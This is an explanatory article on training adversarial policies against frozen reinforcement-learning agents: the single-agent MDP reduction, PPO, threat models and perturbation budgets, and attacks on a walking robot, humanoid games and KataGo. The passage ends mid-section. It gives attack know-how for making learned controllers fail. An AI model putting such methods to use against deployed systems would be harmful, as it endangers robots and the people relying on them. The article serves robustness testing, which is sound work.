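# Training an attacker against a fixed reinforcement-learning agent: sparse rewards and the single-agent reduction

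## What does it mean to train an attacker against a fixed agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers have used this method to build controllers for walking robots and strong players of Go and StarCraft II. It can also train an attacker, a second program whose reward depends on the failure of a program that has already finished training, called the victim. The behaviour the attacker learns is called an adversarial policy. In the basic version, the victim is fixed, or frozen, meaning that the numerical parameters of its neural network don't change while the attacker trains.

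In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, for example, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to topple a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, by pushing on its trunk. The robot was on flat ground and had been commanded to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second. The pushes were horizontal and could reach 100 newtons along each of two axes. That is about a fifth of the weight of the robot, which is roughly 50 kg, so the force is comparable to a firm shove.

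### The robot's problem and the attacker's problem

At each short time step, the world is in some *state*, which here covers the robot's posture and speed, its joint angles and the ground under its feet. The robot's controller sees only part of this. The simpler of the two controllers in the study reads 48 numbers: the commanded velocity, the direction of gravity relative to the body, the body's own velocity, and the position, velocity and last target of each of twelve joints. From these it computes an *action*, a new target position for every joint. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. Freezing a victim means keeping its policy fixed, so a frozen robot still steps sideways when something shoves it but doesn't learn from the shove.

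The *reward* scores each step. Walking robots typically earn it for matching the commanded speed and lose some of it for things like excessive torque. The attacker's reward looks quite different. In the study by Shi and colleagues its core is a penalty for every step on which the robot has not yet failed, with some extra terms that help the attacker learn. One run, from a starting position to a fall or a time limit, is an *episode*. What an agent tries to maximise is the expected *discounted return* of the episode,

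$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 0.99$ and the attacker loses one point per step while the robot stays up. If the robot never falls, the attacker's return is −100. If it falls after 50 steps the losses stop there, and the return is about −39.5. Pushing the return up therefore means bringing the fall forward.

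Put together, these pieces form a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of one agent acting in an environment. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, P, R, \gamma, \mu),$$

with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state, a reward function $R$, the discount factor, and a distribution $\mu$ from which the first state comes. The word "Markov" refers to a restriction on $P$: the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, and the earlier history adds nothing. An agent that reads only part of the state, as the robot does, strictly speaking faces a *partially observable* MDP, although much of the literature uses the simpler notation anyway.

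An MDP has room for one decision-maker. With a robot and an attacker in the same simulation there are two, and the next state depends on the joint targets and on the push together. The model for this case is the *Markov game*, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, use the two-player form

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

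where $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. Each player has its own actions and its own reward function, while the transition function $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ takes both actions and returns the probabilities of the next state. The game is *zero-sum* if $R_\alpha = -R_\nu$, so that whatever one side gains the other loses. A sumo bout fits that description. The robot and its attacker do not quite, because the robot's reward is mostly about walking accurately and the attacker's is about falls. When the victim's policy never changes, the attacker can count it as one more part of the environment, and the game turns back into an MDP with the attacker as its only agent.

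### How the attacker learns

The attackers in all three of these studies learn by *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a method that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues proposed in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and that, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), has become one of the most popular of its kind. It belongs to the policy-gradient family, which changes the policy's parameters directly, in the direction that raises expected return. PPO works in rounds. First the current policy acts for a while, with some randomness in its choices, and the computer records every state, action and reward. Then a second network, which predicts how much return usually follows from a given state, supplies a yardstick: an action after which things went better than predicted has a positive *advantage* $\hat{A}$, and one after which they went worse has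 a negative advantage. Finally the algorithm makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely, going over the same batch of records several times. If pushes to the left just as a left foot lifted tended to bring the robot down sooner than expected, the attacker will push left at that moment more often in the next round. The danger lies in the repeated use of one batch, which can drag the policy much too far on thin evidence. PPO guards against this by maximising

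$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right],$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the recorded action divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the objective offers nothing more for raising a good action's probability past 1.2 times its old value, or for lowering a bad action's below 0.8 times.

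This procedure does not require access to the victim's internals. PPO trains the attacker from the attacker's states, actions and rewards, and never differentiates through the victim's network. It is therefore well suited to attacking a system that one can run without being able to inspect it.

### Two ways to reach the victim

Besides attackers that push the robot's body, Shi and colleagues trained attackers that falsify the robot's estimate of its own orientation or overwrite the velocity commands it receives. All of these belong to one channel of attack, in which the attacker disturbs what the victim senses, what it is told to do, or what it physically feels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that disturbed observations are among the most studied forms of attack on reinforcement learning. In such an attack, the victim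 acts on $s_\nu + a_\alpha$ instead of its true state $s_\nu$, where $a_\alpha$ is the attacker's small addition.

Often an attacker has no such access. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records only by walking about in front of it, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building vanish. Likewise, a trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data but cannot alter anyone else's orders. Their attacker therefore uses the second channel and controls another agent in the victim's world. One of their simulated games, You Shall Not Pass, has two humanoid robots, a runner and a blocker. The runner wins by reaching the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. The attacker controls the blocker, and since the runner observes the positions of the blocker's joints, every movement of the blocker changes the input to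 the runner's network, even if the two bodies do not touch. The victim's policy has the form $\pi_\nu(s_\nu, s_\alpha)$, and the attacker can directly influence only the second argument.

The right channel for the attack depends on what could go wrong. For a robot alone in a tunnel, the attacker mostly represents bad luck, such as a slippery patch or a drifting sensor, so direct disturbances are the obvious model. In traffic or a competitive game, the trouble comes from how others behave.

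### What a threat model has to state

To interpret a report that a robot fell over under attack, readers need to know what the attacker could see and do. Security researchers specify this in a *threat model*, which covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers.

The attacker's goal must be chosen carefully, because an attacker that minimises the victim's own training reward may only make the robot walk badly, which is a much smaller problem than making it fall onto its sensors. Shi and colleagues therefore count only safety failures, such as a fall or a collision of the robot's base. Zheng and colleagues use an even simpler measure, a yes-or-no indicator of whether the victim completed its task, and train the attacker to lower its average. In the games of Gleave and colleagues, the attacker's goal is to win.

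Attacks are usually classified by how much the attacker knows, as *white-box* or *black-box*. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system, but may be able to send it inputs and observe the outputs. *Grey-box* attackers fall in between and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. In reinforcement learning, the most important distinction is whether the attacker has access to the victim's parameters and internal activations.

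Black-box attacks differ in what they let the attacker use. Gleave and colleagues deny their attacker any view of the victim's weights but allow it unlimited access to the victim's actions, which in practice means millions of steps of play against a copy. Zheng and colleagues also rule out using the victim's training rewards, because a deployed system no longer uses them and an outsider could hardly obtain them. Gleave and colleagues' attack already met this condition, but Zheng and colleagues object that SA-RL, another black-box method, relies on those rewards. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, arguing that existing test-time attacks typically assume broad knowledge that attackers often lack once a system is in use. It adds that even the workaround of training an imitation of the victim requires records of its behaviour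 or the ability to query it. This criticism seems fair for a hostile outsider but applies much less to a developer, who owns the simulator and can run the victim as often as the computing budget allows.

The attacker's powers include the channel it may use and how far it may go within that channel. For direct disturbances the limit is the *perturbation budget*. Without one the exercise is pointless, since anybody can knock over a 50-kg robot with 10,000 newtons, an example that Shi and colleagues use themselves. Against the more capable of their two controllers, one that had already served in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground terrain, they set these limits:

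| What the attacker disturbs | Largest allowed value |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s |
| Error in estimated roll, pitch and yaw | 3° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N |

They also limited how fast the orientation error could change, to a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step. The error therefore needs at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3 degrees, and at least 0.4 seconds to swing from one extreme to the other. They based the 3-degree limit on a comparison of the robot's own estimate with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor, where the error peaked at almost that value. They did not perturb the joint sensor readings because they considered modern joint sensors almost error-free.

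An attacker that controls an opponent usually has no numerical budget of this kind. Its limits are the strength of its simulated body and the rules of the game. For example, in the penalty shootout that Gleave and colleagues use, a goalie that strays more than 3 units from the goal cannot win. Within those limits the attacker may do anything, including things no sensible opponent would try.

### Why the victim holds still, and who trains the attacker

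Many trained policies are deployed frozen, so a fixed victim is a realistic assumption as well as a mathematically convenient one. Gleave and colleagues point out that the standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, because further training could introduce untested faults. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) describes another setting, in which walking policies increasingly serve as ready-made components that other software steers by sending velocity commands. The people who build on such a component often cannot retrain it, or would find it impractical. In either case, the attacker can train indefinitely against a victim that does not adapt.

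These attacks all happen at test time, after the victim has finished learning. NIST treats *poisoning* as a separate class of attack, in which an adversary tampers with the training process, for example by corrupting the data the victim learns from.

Researchers in these studies train attackers to find faults, and developers have good reason to do the same before release. A well-trained walking robot rarely falls, which makes its remaining weaknesses hard to find. Engineers have traditionally tested such robots with a fixed set of shoves and terrains. Shi and colleagues argue that this covers only a narrow range of what can go wrong, and that a blind search through every possible sequence of disturbances quickly becomes infeasible. A learned attacker concentrates the search on the sequences that seem to be working. Developers can then include those sequences in further training to repair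 the weakness.

A trained attacker can test a humanoid robot with dozens of joints and an opponent in its way, but it provides no formal guarantee. Mathematical verification is more rigorous because it can in principle prove that a controller meets a specification. However, Gleave and colleagues noted in 2019 that existing verification techniques were practical only in simple environments where the disturbances had few dimensions.

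## Why does freezing the victim leave a single-agent problem?

In a two-player Markov game, the probabilities of the next state depend on both players' actions, but the attacker chooses only its own. A victim that is still learning may respond differently to the same action later, which makes it harder for the attacker to account for. A frozen victim chooses its actions with fixed probabilities in each state, so the attacker can treat them as part of the environment.

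### Averaging over the victim's actions

Let $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ be the probability that the game's transition function gives to the next state $s'$, and $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ the probability that the frozen victim picks $a_\nu$. Both players move at the same moment, so once the state is given, the victim's choice does not depend on the attacker's. Weighting each victim action by its probability and adding up gives the attacker's own transition function:

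$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

Suppose the attacker pushes a steadily walking robot as it chooses its next step. The robot takes a wide step with probability 0.6 and a narrow one with probability 0.4. The push leaves it off balance with probability 0.1 after a wide step and 0.6 after a narrow one. The attacker doesn't control which step the robot takes, but it can count on an overall probability of $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ that the push leaves the robot off balance, which already averages over both steps.

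The attacker's reward goes through the same averaging:

$$R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

These two functions form an MDP together with the game's states, the attacker's actions, the discount factor and the starting distribution. Gleave and colleagues write the reduction slightly differently, leaving the victim's action inside $T$ as a random draw from $\pi_\nu$ instead of averaging over it. The two versions are equivalent, but theirs is closer to the implementation, where the simulator runs the victim's network at every step and never computes the sum.

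$T_\alpha$ depends only on the present state and the attacker's action, because the victim chooses its action from the present state alone. It is also *stationary*, meaning it stays the same throughout training, because neither the victim's rule nor the physics changes. The result of a push early in training is therefore still good evidence of what a similar push will do later. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume stationarity, so PPO or any other such algorithm can train the attacker without modification.

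The argument also applies to the defending side. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026), which sets an attacker against a defender trying to detect it, gives the general result that once either player commits to a policy, the other faces an MDP.

### The same step for falsified inputs

An attacker that falsifies the victim's readings leaves the world itself alone. At each step there are then two versions of the state, the true one, which governs the physics, and the false one, which governs the victim's decision. If the victim's policy is deterministic and the attacker adds $\delta$ to the reading, the next state follows $P(s' \mid s, \pi(s+\delta))$. For a victim that randomises, the averaging works as before, with $\hat{s} = s + \delta$ as the false reading:

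$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The proof that this is an MDP for the attacker comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. Their model, the *state-adversarial MDP*, adds to an ordinary MDP a set $B(s)$ of the false readings that the attacker may present in state $s$. For any fixed victim, they show, there is an ordinary MDP whose optimal policy is the optimal attack. The attacker's action in it is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the victim's:

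$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a)\, R(s, a, s')}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a)}.$$

The fraction is needed because this reward depends on the state reached, which is evidence of what the victim did. In the example above, the robot takes a narrow step 40% of the time, but among the cases where it ends up off balance, the share is $0.24 / 0.30$, or 80%. The average reward for that outcome must therefore weight narrow steps at 80%.

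The proof enforces the perturbation budget by giving the attacker a constant reward for any false reading outside the permitted set $B(s)$, set so low that breaking the budget is never worthwhile. If the victim's reward is between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, the constant must be below −100, the lowest return an attacker could get by staying within the budget forever. In practice it is simpler to make violations impossible. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker's network propose any disturbance and then project the result back into $B(s)$.

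The 2020 paper shows how much such an attack can do in a toy world with three states and two actions. Without an attack, a victim following the best policy collects a discounted total reward of 100. The attacker can report any state as any other. It picks one false state to show for each true one so that the victim always takes the wrong action, and the total falls to 0. A victim that ignores its observations and picks actions by coin toss collects 50 with or without the attack.

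Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *RAT*, but they separate the attacker's reward from the victim's and learn it from human judgements about which of two stretches of behaviour is closer to what the attacker wants. The transition function stays the same because it never involved a reward. The reduction therefore holds whether the attacker wants the robot to fall, turn left or walk in circles, as long as the attacker's reward depends on the current step and not on anything missing from the state.

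*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker alter the true state, the victim's observation, its action and its reward, and splits each time step into four sub-steps, one for each. The attacker's state records what has happened so far within the step. Because four sub-steps make up one step of real time, the discount factor is replaced by its fourth root, so 0.9 becomes about 0.974. The paper proves that solving the resulting *meta-MDP* gives the best attack, and that its size grows only polynomially with the sizes of the original problem and the victim's policy. Tampering with the reward is the weakest attack against a frozen victim, because a victim that no longer learns behaves the same whatever reward it receives.

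When two players both see the true state, freezing either one leaves the other with an ordinary MDP. This symmetry breaks when one player is an attacker that falsifies the other's readings. Even with the attacker frozen, the victim cannot see the true state, so it faces a harder, partially observed problem, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out in 2021.

### A best response need not be random

The policy that scores highest against one given opponent policy is a *best response* to it. The reduction turns the search for a best response into the search for an optimal policy in an MDP, and the theory of MDPs has a good deal to say about those. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return the attacker can get from state $s$. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

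$$V^*(s) = \max_{a_\alpha} \left[ R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

The bracket has a single value for each action. An attacker that mixes actions gets a weighted average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest of them. So an MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal deterministic policy, in which the attacker always takes the same action in a given state.

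Matching pennies, a game with a single state, illustrates this. Two players each show heads or tails. The attacker wins 1 from the victim if the coins match and loses 1 to the victim otherwise. If a frozen victim shows heads 60% of the time, an attacker that always shows heads wins 60% of the rounds and loses 40%, gaining $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ a round on average. If the attacker instead shows heads with probability $q$, its average gain is $0.2(2q - 1)$, which is largest at $q = 1$.

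The *value* of matching pennies, the average result when both sides play as well as possible, is 0, so the victim's loss of 0.2 a round comes entirely from its own bias. Researchers call this gap the victim's exploitability. The attacker's rule is also exploitable, because an opponent free to respond would show tails every time and win 1 a round from it. In a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, and here that requires both to toss fair coins.

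The same contrast holds for Markov games with many states. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (2025) cites the standard result that a zero-sum discounted game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium if the players may randomise. An attacker trained against one frozen victim neither needs nor gets the protection of an equilibrium strategy, so its policy may do very well against that victim but very badly against another.

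Pushes on a robot vary continuously, so the finite theorem does not quite cover them. With finitely many states, the result still holds if the permitted actions form a closed and bounded set and small changes in the action cause only small changes in the transition probabilities and the reward. A perturbation budget such as "any horizontal push of up to 100 newtons" defines such a set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this version of the result for an adversary that picks the transition probabilities. Robots also have continuous states, which require further technical conditions.

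The one real exception arises when an attacker, to avoid detection, must keep some measure of suspicious behaviour, totalled over the whole attack, within a limit. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies such a case and finds an optimal attack that is stationary but randomised. Randomising can help because a deterministic attack may have to either stay well under the limit or exceed it, while a mixture can meet it exactly.

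### A robot that falls on the second push

Matching pennies has no future to plan for, because each round starts afresh. A robot usually has to lose its balance before it can fall. Keep the probability of 0.3 that a push puts the steady robot off balance, and assume that it otherwise stays steady. In the off-balance state, let a second push make it fall with probability 0.3 after a wide step and 0.8 after a narrow one. With the same 60:40 mix of steps, this averages out at 0.5. A robot that does not fall recovers and is steady again. The attacker earns 1 for a fall, which ends the episode, and nothing otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of pushing at every step are

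$$V_{\text{steady}} = 0.9\,(0.3\, V_{\text{off}} + 0.7\, V_{\text{steady}}),$$
$$V_{\text{off}} = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5\, V_{\text{steady}}.$$

The first equation gives $V_{\text{steady}} = (0.27/0.37)\, V_{\text{off}}$. Substituting this into the second gives $V_{\text{off}} \approx 0.744$ and $V_{\text{steady}} \approx 0.543$. If the attacker can keep pushing indefinitely, the robot is certain to fall eventually, after an average of 8.7 pushes from the steady state. The values are below 1 only because discounting makes later falls worth less.

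The first successful push earns no reward, but it raises the attacker's expected discounted reward from 0.543 to 0.744. A planning algorithm can calculate these values by working backwards. It starts with both values at 0 and applies the two equations repeatedly. After one pass, the off-balance state is worth 0.5 and the steady state is worth 0. The steady state's value rises to 0.135 after the second pass and about 0.220 after the third, and it approaches 0.543 with further passes. The largest remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth with every pass because the discount factor is 0.9. The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues proves the same kind of convergence for attacks on observations.

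The attacker now has a second option, a trip that it can try only while the robot is steady. The trip makes the robot fall immediately with probability 0.05 and otherwise does nothing. An attacker that looks only one step ahead will always prefer the trip, because it has some chance of an immediate reward and the push has none. That attacker's value is $0.05 / (1 - 0.9 \times 0.95)$, about 0.345, well below the 0.543 it would get by pushing.

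Many methods for falsifying observations compute each disturbance separately, usually to keep the victim from its best action at that step, and can miss a sequence that leads it into a trap. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, call such attacks *myopic*. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still make the same complaint about white-box attacks that follow the gradients of the victim's network. Formulating the attack as an MDP addresses this fault in principle, since an optimal policy accounts for later consequences by definition, but training may not find that policy. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks for neural-network attackers because the theorem guarantees that a best attack exists, not that a network will learn it.

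### What has to go into the state

The derivation assumed that the victim acts only on the present state, but many victims also use memory. Suppose a matching-pennies player always shows the opposite of what the attacker showed in the previous round. After the first round, an attacker that always shows heads loses every time, while one that alternates between heads and tails wins every time. The victim is still frozen because its rule never changes, but the attacker needs a larger state that includes its own previous move.

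A *recurrent* neural network, such as an LSTM, has a memory of the same kind. It carries a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, from one step to the next, and chooses its action from $h$ and the latest observation. The attacker's MDP then has states $(s, h)$, and the environment updates both. The victims are LSTMs in three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues use, but the MDP in their paper includes only the states of the game. Strictly speaking, attackers in those games faced a partially observed problem, since a black-box attacker cannot read $h$. Leaving out $h$ does not seem to have done much harm, as the attackers learned to beat most of their victims. An attacker with its own memory could recover some of the missing information, because $h$ is computed from what the victim has observed so far.

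Private information has a similar effect. A frozen opponent might favour heads 60:40 in half of the episodes and tails 60:40 in the others, without the attacker knowing which kind of episode it is in. If the attacker ignores past rounds, heads and tails look equally likely, and it gains nothing on average. If it keeps count, it soon has a good idea of the bias, and over a long episode its gain approaches 0.2 a round. The problem still has one decision-maker and a stationary environment, but the best policy now depends on the history. *DREAM* (2025), a framework for testing AI systems by automated attack, treats its targets this way, as systems whose hidden files, internal logic and security settings the attacker cannot see. Its attacker acts on a *belief state*, a running summary of what it has found out.

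The limits on the attacker can also depend on its past actions. Shi and colleagues capped how fast the orientation error could change, so their attacker's next options depend on the last error it applied, and the state must include that error. If a budget allows twenty pushes per episode, the state must also include the number left.

The most serious complication is a victim that learns. If a matching-pennies victim adjusts its bias after each loss, it will gradually show heads less often, and the gain of 0.2 for an attacker that always shows heads will shrink and then become a loss. For anyone who models only the coins, the environment will have changed and old data will be misleading. If the attacker is learning too, the two may keep adapting to each other in a cycle.

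In principle, the state can be enlarged again, this time to include everything that determines how the victim learns. *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes* (Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues, 2025) does this for a small computer network with three assets, each either compromised or secure. The defender uses Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run reward of every action in every state, here 36 numbers. The attacker knows the game and the learning rule and sees every move, so it can calculate the defender's table at any moment. With the table included in the state, the attacker faces an MDP again, and the paper proves that this MDP has an optimal stationary policy. In the experiments, the attacker did much better than the defender. The defender had applied the single-agent reduction too, by treating the attacker as part of its environment,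 even though the attacker was not fixed, as the reduction requires.

Including the victim's learning state makes the problem much larger. A game with eight network states (nine counting the end of the game) gained 36 continuous dimensions. For a victim that is a large neural network in training, the learning state would include every parameter, and no outsider could track it. For deep networks, the reduction therefore depends in practice on freezing the victim.

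### Why the attacker still has to learn

An attacker that knew $T_\alpha$ could calculate its best policy without any trials, as in the falling-robot example. But it would need to know both the rules of the game and the victim's policy to calculate $T_\alpha$. Gleave and colleagues note that a black-box attacker doesn't know the victim's policy, even when it knows the rules. In the robot example, the attacker might know from the simulator that a push after a narrow step puts the robot off balance with probability 0.6. It still could not calculate the overall probability of 0.3 without knowing the 60:40 mix of steps.

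The attacker can estimate that probability by pushing the robot repeatedly and counting the outcomes. Estimating it to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 320 pushes from the steady state. PPO never makes this estimate, but it also depends on trials.

White-box access to the victim does not remove the need to learn. Sun and colleagues study an attacker that can read the victim's policy but does not know the environment's dynamics, so $T_\alpha$ is still unknown. McMahan and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows both can construct the MDP and use a planning algorithm, while any other attacker can run a learning algorithm as it interacts with the victim. In large problems, even a fully informed attacker usually has to learn, because there are too many states to list, such as all the postures of a humanoid robot.

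Freezing the victim also doesn't make the remaining problem small. An attacker that falsifies observations has one possible action for every observation it is allowed to show the victim. Sun and colleagues point out that when the victim plays Atari video games, the attacker must produce a whole image at every step, while the victim chooses among at most 18 moves. In large teams, the difficulty is choosing which agents to attack. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that every victim is fixed and treats them all as part of the environment, yet proves that this choice is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

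## What happens when the attacker plays as the victim's opponent?

In 2019 Gleave and colleagues applied the single-agent reduction to simulated robots trained for competitive games. The victims came from a collection that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. These robots had trained in pairs for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps by *self-play*, in which each robot practised against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent. One might expect this training to produce robust players, since it punishes any weakness that a practice opponent learns to exploit.

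Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train an attacker against each frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attacker received a reward only at the end of the episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so it had no guidance on how to win.

### A blocker that never stands up

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker from Bansal's collection stopped the runner in 47% of games. The trained attacker stopped the same runner in 86% of games without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. In Kick and Defend, the penalty shootout, the attacking goalie also stayed on the ground.

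The victims had presumably met few opponents that lay on the floor, so Gleave and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar behaviour alone would defeat them. They used one opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. In You Shall Not Pass and two sumo games, these opponents won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone rarely defeated the victims. In Kick and Defend, they won 30% to 50% of the time. The kicker evidently misses often even when nobody is defending properly, so a high win rate for an attacker in that game is weaker evidence.

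The random opponent's results also suggest how sparse the reward was. A newly initialised attacker acts more or less at random, so it must have lost nearly all its early games in You Shall Not Pass, but it still won often enough for PPO to learn.

In the most informative control, Gleave and colleagues blindfolded the runner by replacing its readings of the blocker's position with fixed values typical of the start of a game. Against the blindfolded runner, the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but the attacker lost 99% of its games. The attacker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, and hardly at all by physically blocking it. However, the 99% is poor evidence that a blindfolded runner is robust in general, because this attacker had trained against a runner that could see it.

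The normal runner did worse because it could not ignore the attacker's posture. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, since it can always ignore what it doesn't need. The players also have no simple ranking, because the blindfolded runner does worse than the normal one against an ordinary blocker but far better against the attacker. Game theorists call such relationships *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no option is best against everything. Gleave and colleagues therefore advise caution with self-play, which can miss weaknesses that only a very different opponent would expose.

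### Sumo and the number of joints

The attack was less successful in sumo. Two humanoid robots meet in a round arena, and a player wins by staying upright after the other has fallen, so an attacker that lies down loses immediately. The attacker instead learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts, less often than the best ordinary opponents did. A rule change also helped the attacker a little. In Bansal's version, a fall before any contact was a draw, but Gleave and colleagues counted it as a loss for the player that fell, so the attacker could win without touching the victim.

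They then repeated the sumo experiment with four-legged "ant" robots, and the attack performed poorly against them. They hypothesized that a victim is easier to attack when the attacker controls more of the numbers it observes. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 of those numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. The results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate this effect, because the two bodies also differ in other ways. For example, a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple than a two-legged one.

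Gleave and colleagues recorded the 128 activations of each victim's policy network as it played. They fitted a statistical model to the activations produced by an ordinary opponent and measured how probable the activations produced by other opponents were under it. The attacker produced the least probable activations. But those produced by the random opponent, which almost never won outside Kick and Defend, were only slightly more probable. Pushing the network into unusual states may be part of the attack, but it cannot fully explain why the attacker wins.

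### Looking ahead through the victim's own moves

The humanoid victims were research models that played their games far worse than people could. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, then the best publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, to surround territory. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

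KataGo's neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The program can pick a move directly from those probabilities or search possible continuations first. The amount of search is measured in *visits* per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search and became superhuman beyond about 128 visits.

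Wang and colleagues let their attacker run KataGo's frozen network on any position, but not read its parameters. Anyone with a copy of the program has this grey-box access. Because the rules of Go are also public, the attacker could use the victim's likely replies in its own search.

The method adapts *Monte Carlo tree search*, which KataGo also uses. The search builds a tree of possible continuations by repeatedly walking down from the current position and adding a new position at the end of each walk. When it is the searching player's turn at a position $x$, the walk goes to the next position $c$ with the highest value of

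$$\bar V(c) + k\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimated result over the positions explored from $c$ onwards, $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability that the player's network gives to the move, and $S$ is the number of positions explored so far. The constant $k$ sets the weight of the second term, which favours promising moves that the search has explored little.

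An ordinary search applies this formula to the opponent's turns with the sides reversed, which assumes that the opponent evaluates positions in the same way. It would therefore miss the mistakes an attacker is looking for. *Adversarial* tree search instead samples the opponent's moves at random from the frozen victim's network. The tree then includes blunders the victim is likely to make, and the attacker can choose moves that lead to them.

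This basic version models a victim that does not search. A more accurate version runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. One attacker that had trained only against KataGo without search won 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits when it used the basic version, and 88% when it used the more accurate one. The strongest attacker did well with the basic version even against heavy search, presumably because it had trained against a victim that searched.

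### Starting with weaker victims

Wang and colleagues started the attacker's network from random parameters because grey-box access did not allow them to copy KataGo's. A random start also made the attacker more likely to learn a strategy other than playing Go well. But a beginner almost never beats a strong Go program by chance, so the reward was much harder to reach than in You Shall Not Pass.

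Part of the solution came from KataGo's training method. The network learns to predict more than the winner, including which player will own each point of the board, so it learns something even from lost games. The attacker trained this way on games against the frozen victim, using only the positions where it was the attacker's turn.

The other part was a *curriculum*, a sequence of opponents ordered from easy to hard. KataGo's developers publish networks saved at many points in its training. The attacker began against an early network and moved to a later one once it was winning more than half its games. For the strongest attacker, the sequence had 28 stages. The first ten used successively later networks and the eleventh used the strongest network, all without search. The remaining stages kept that network and increased its search from 2 visits to 131,072. In most of these later stages,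 the attacker had to win 75% of games before moving on.

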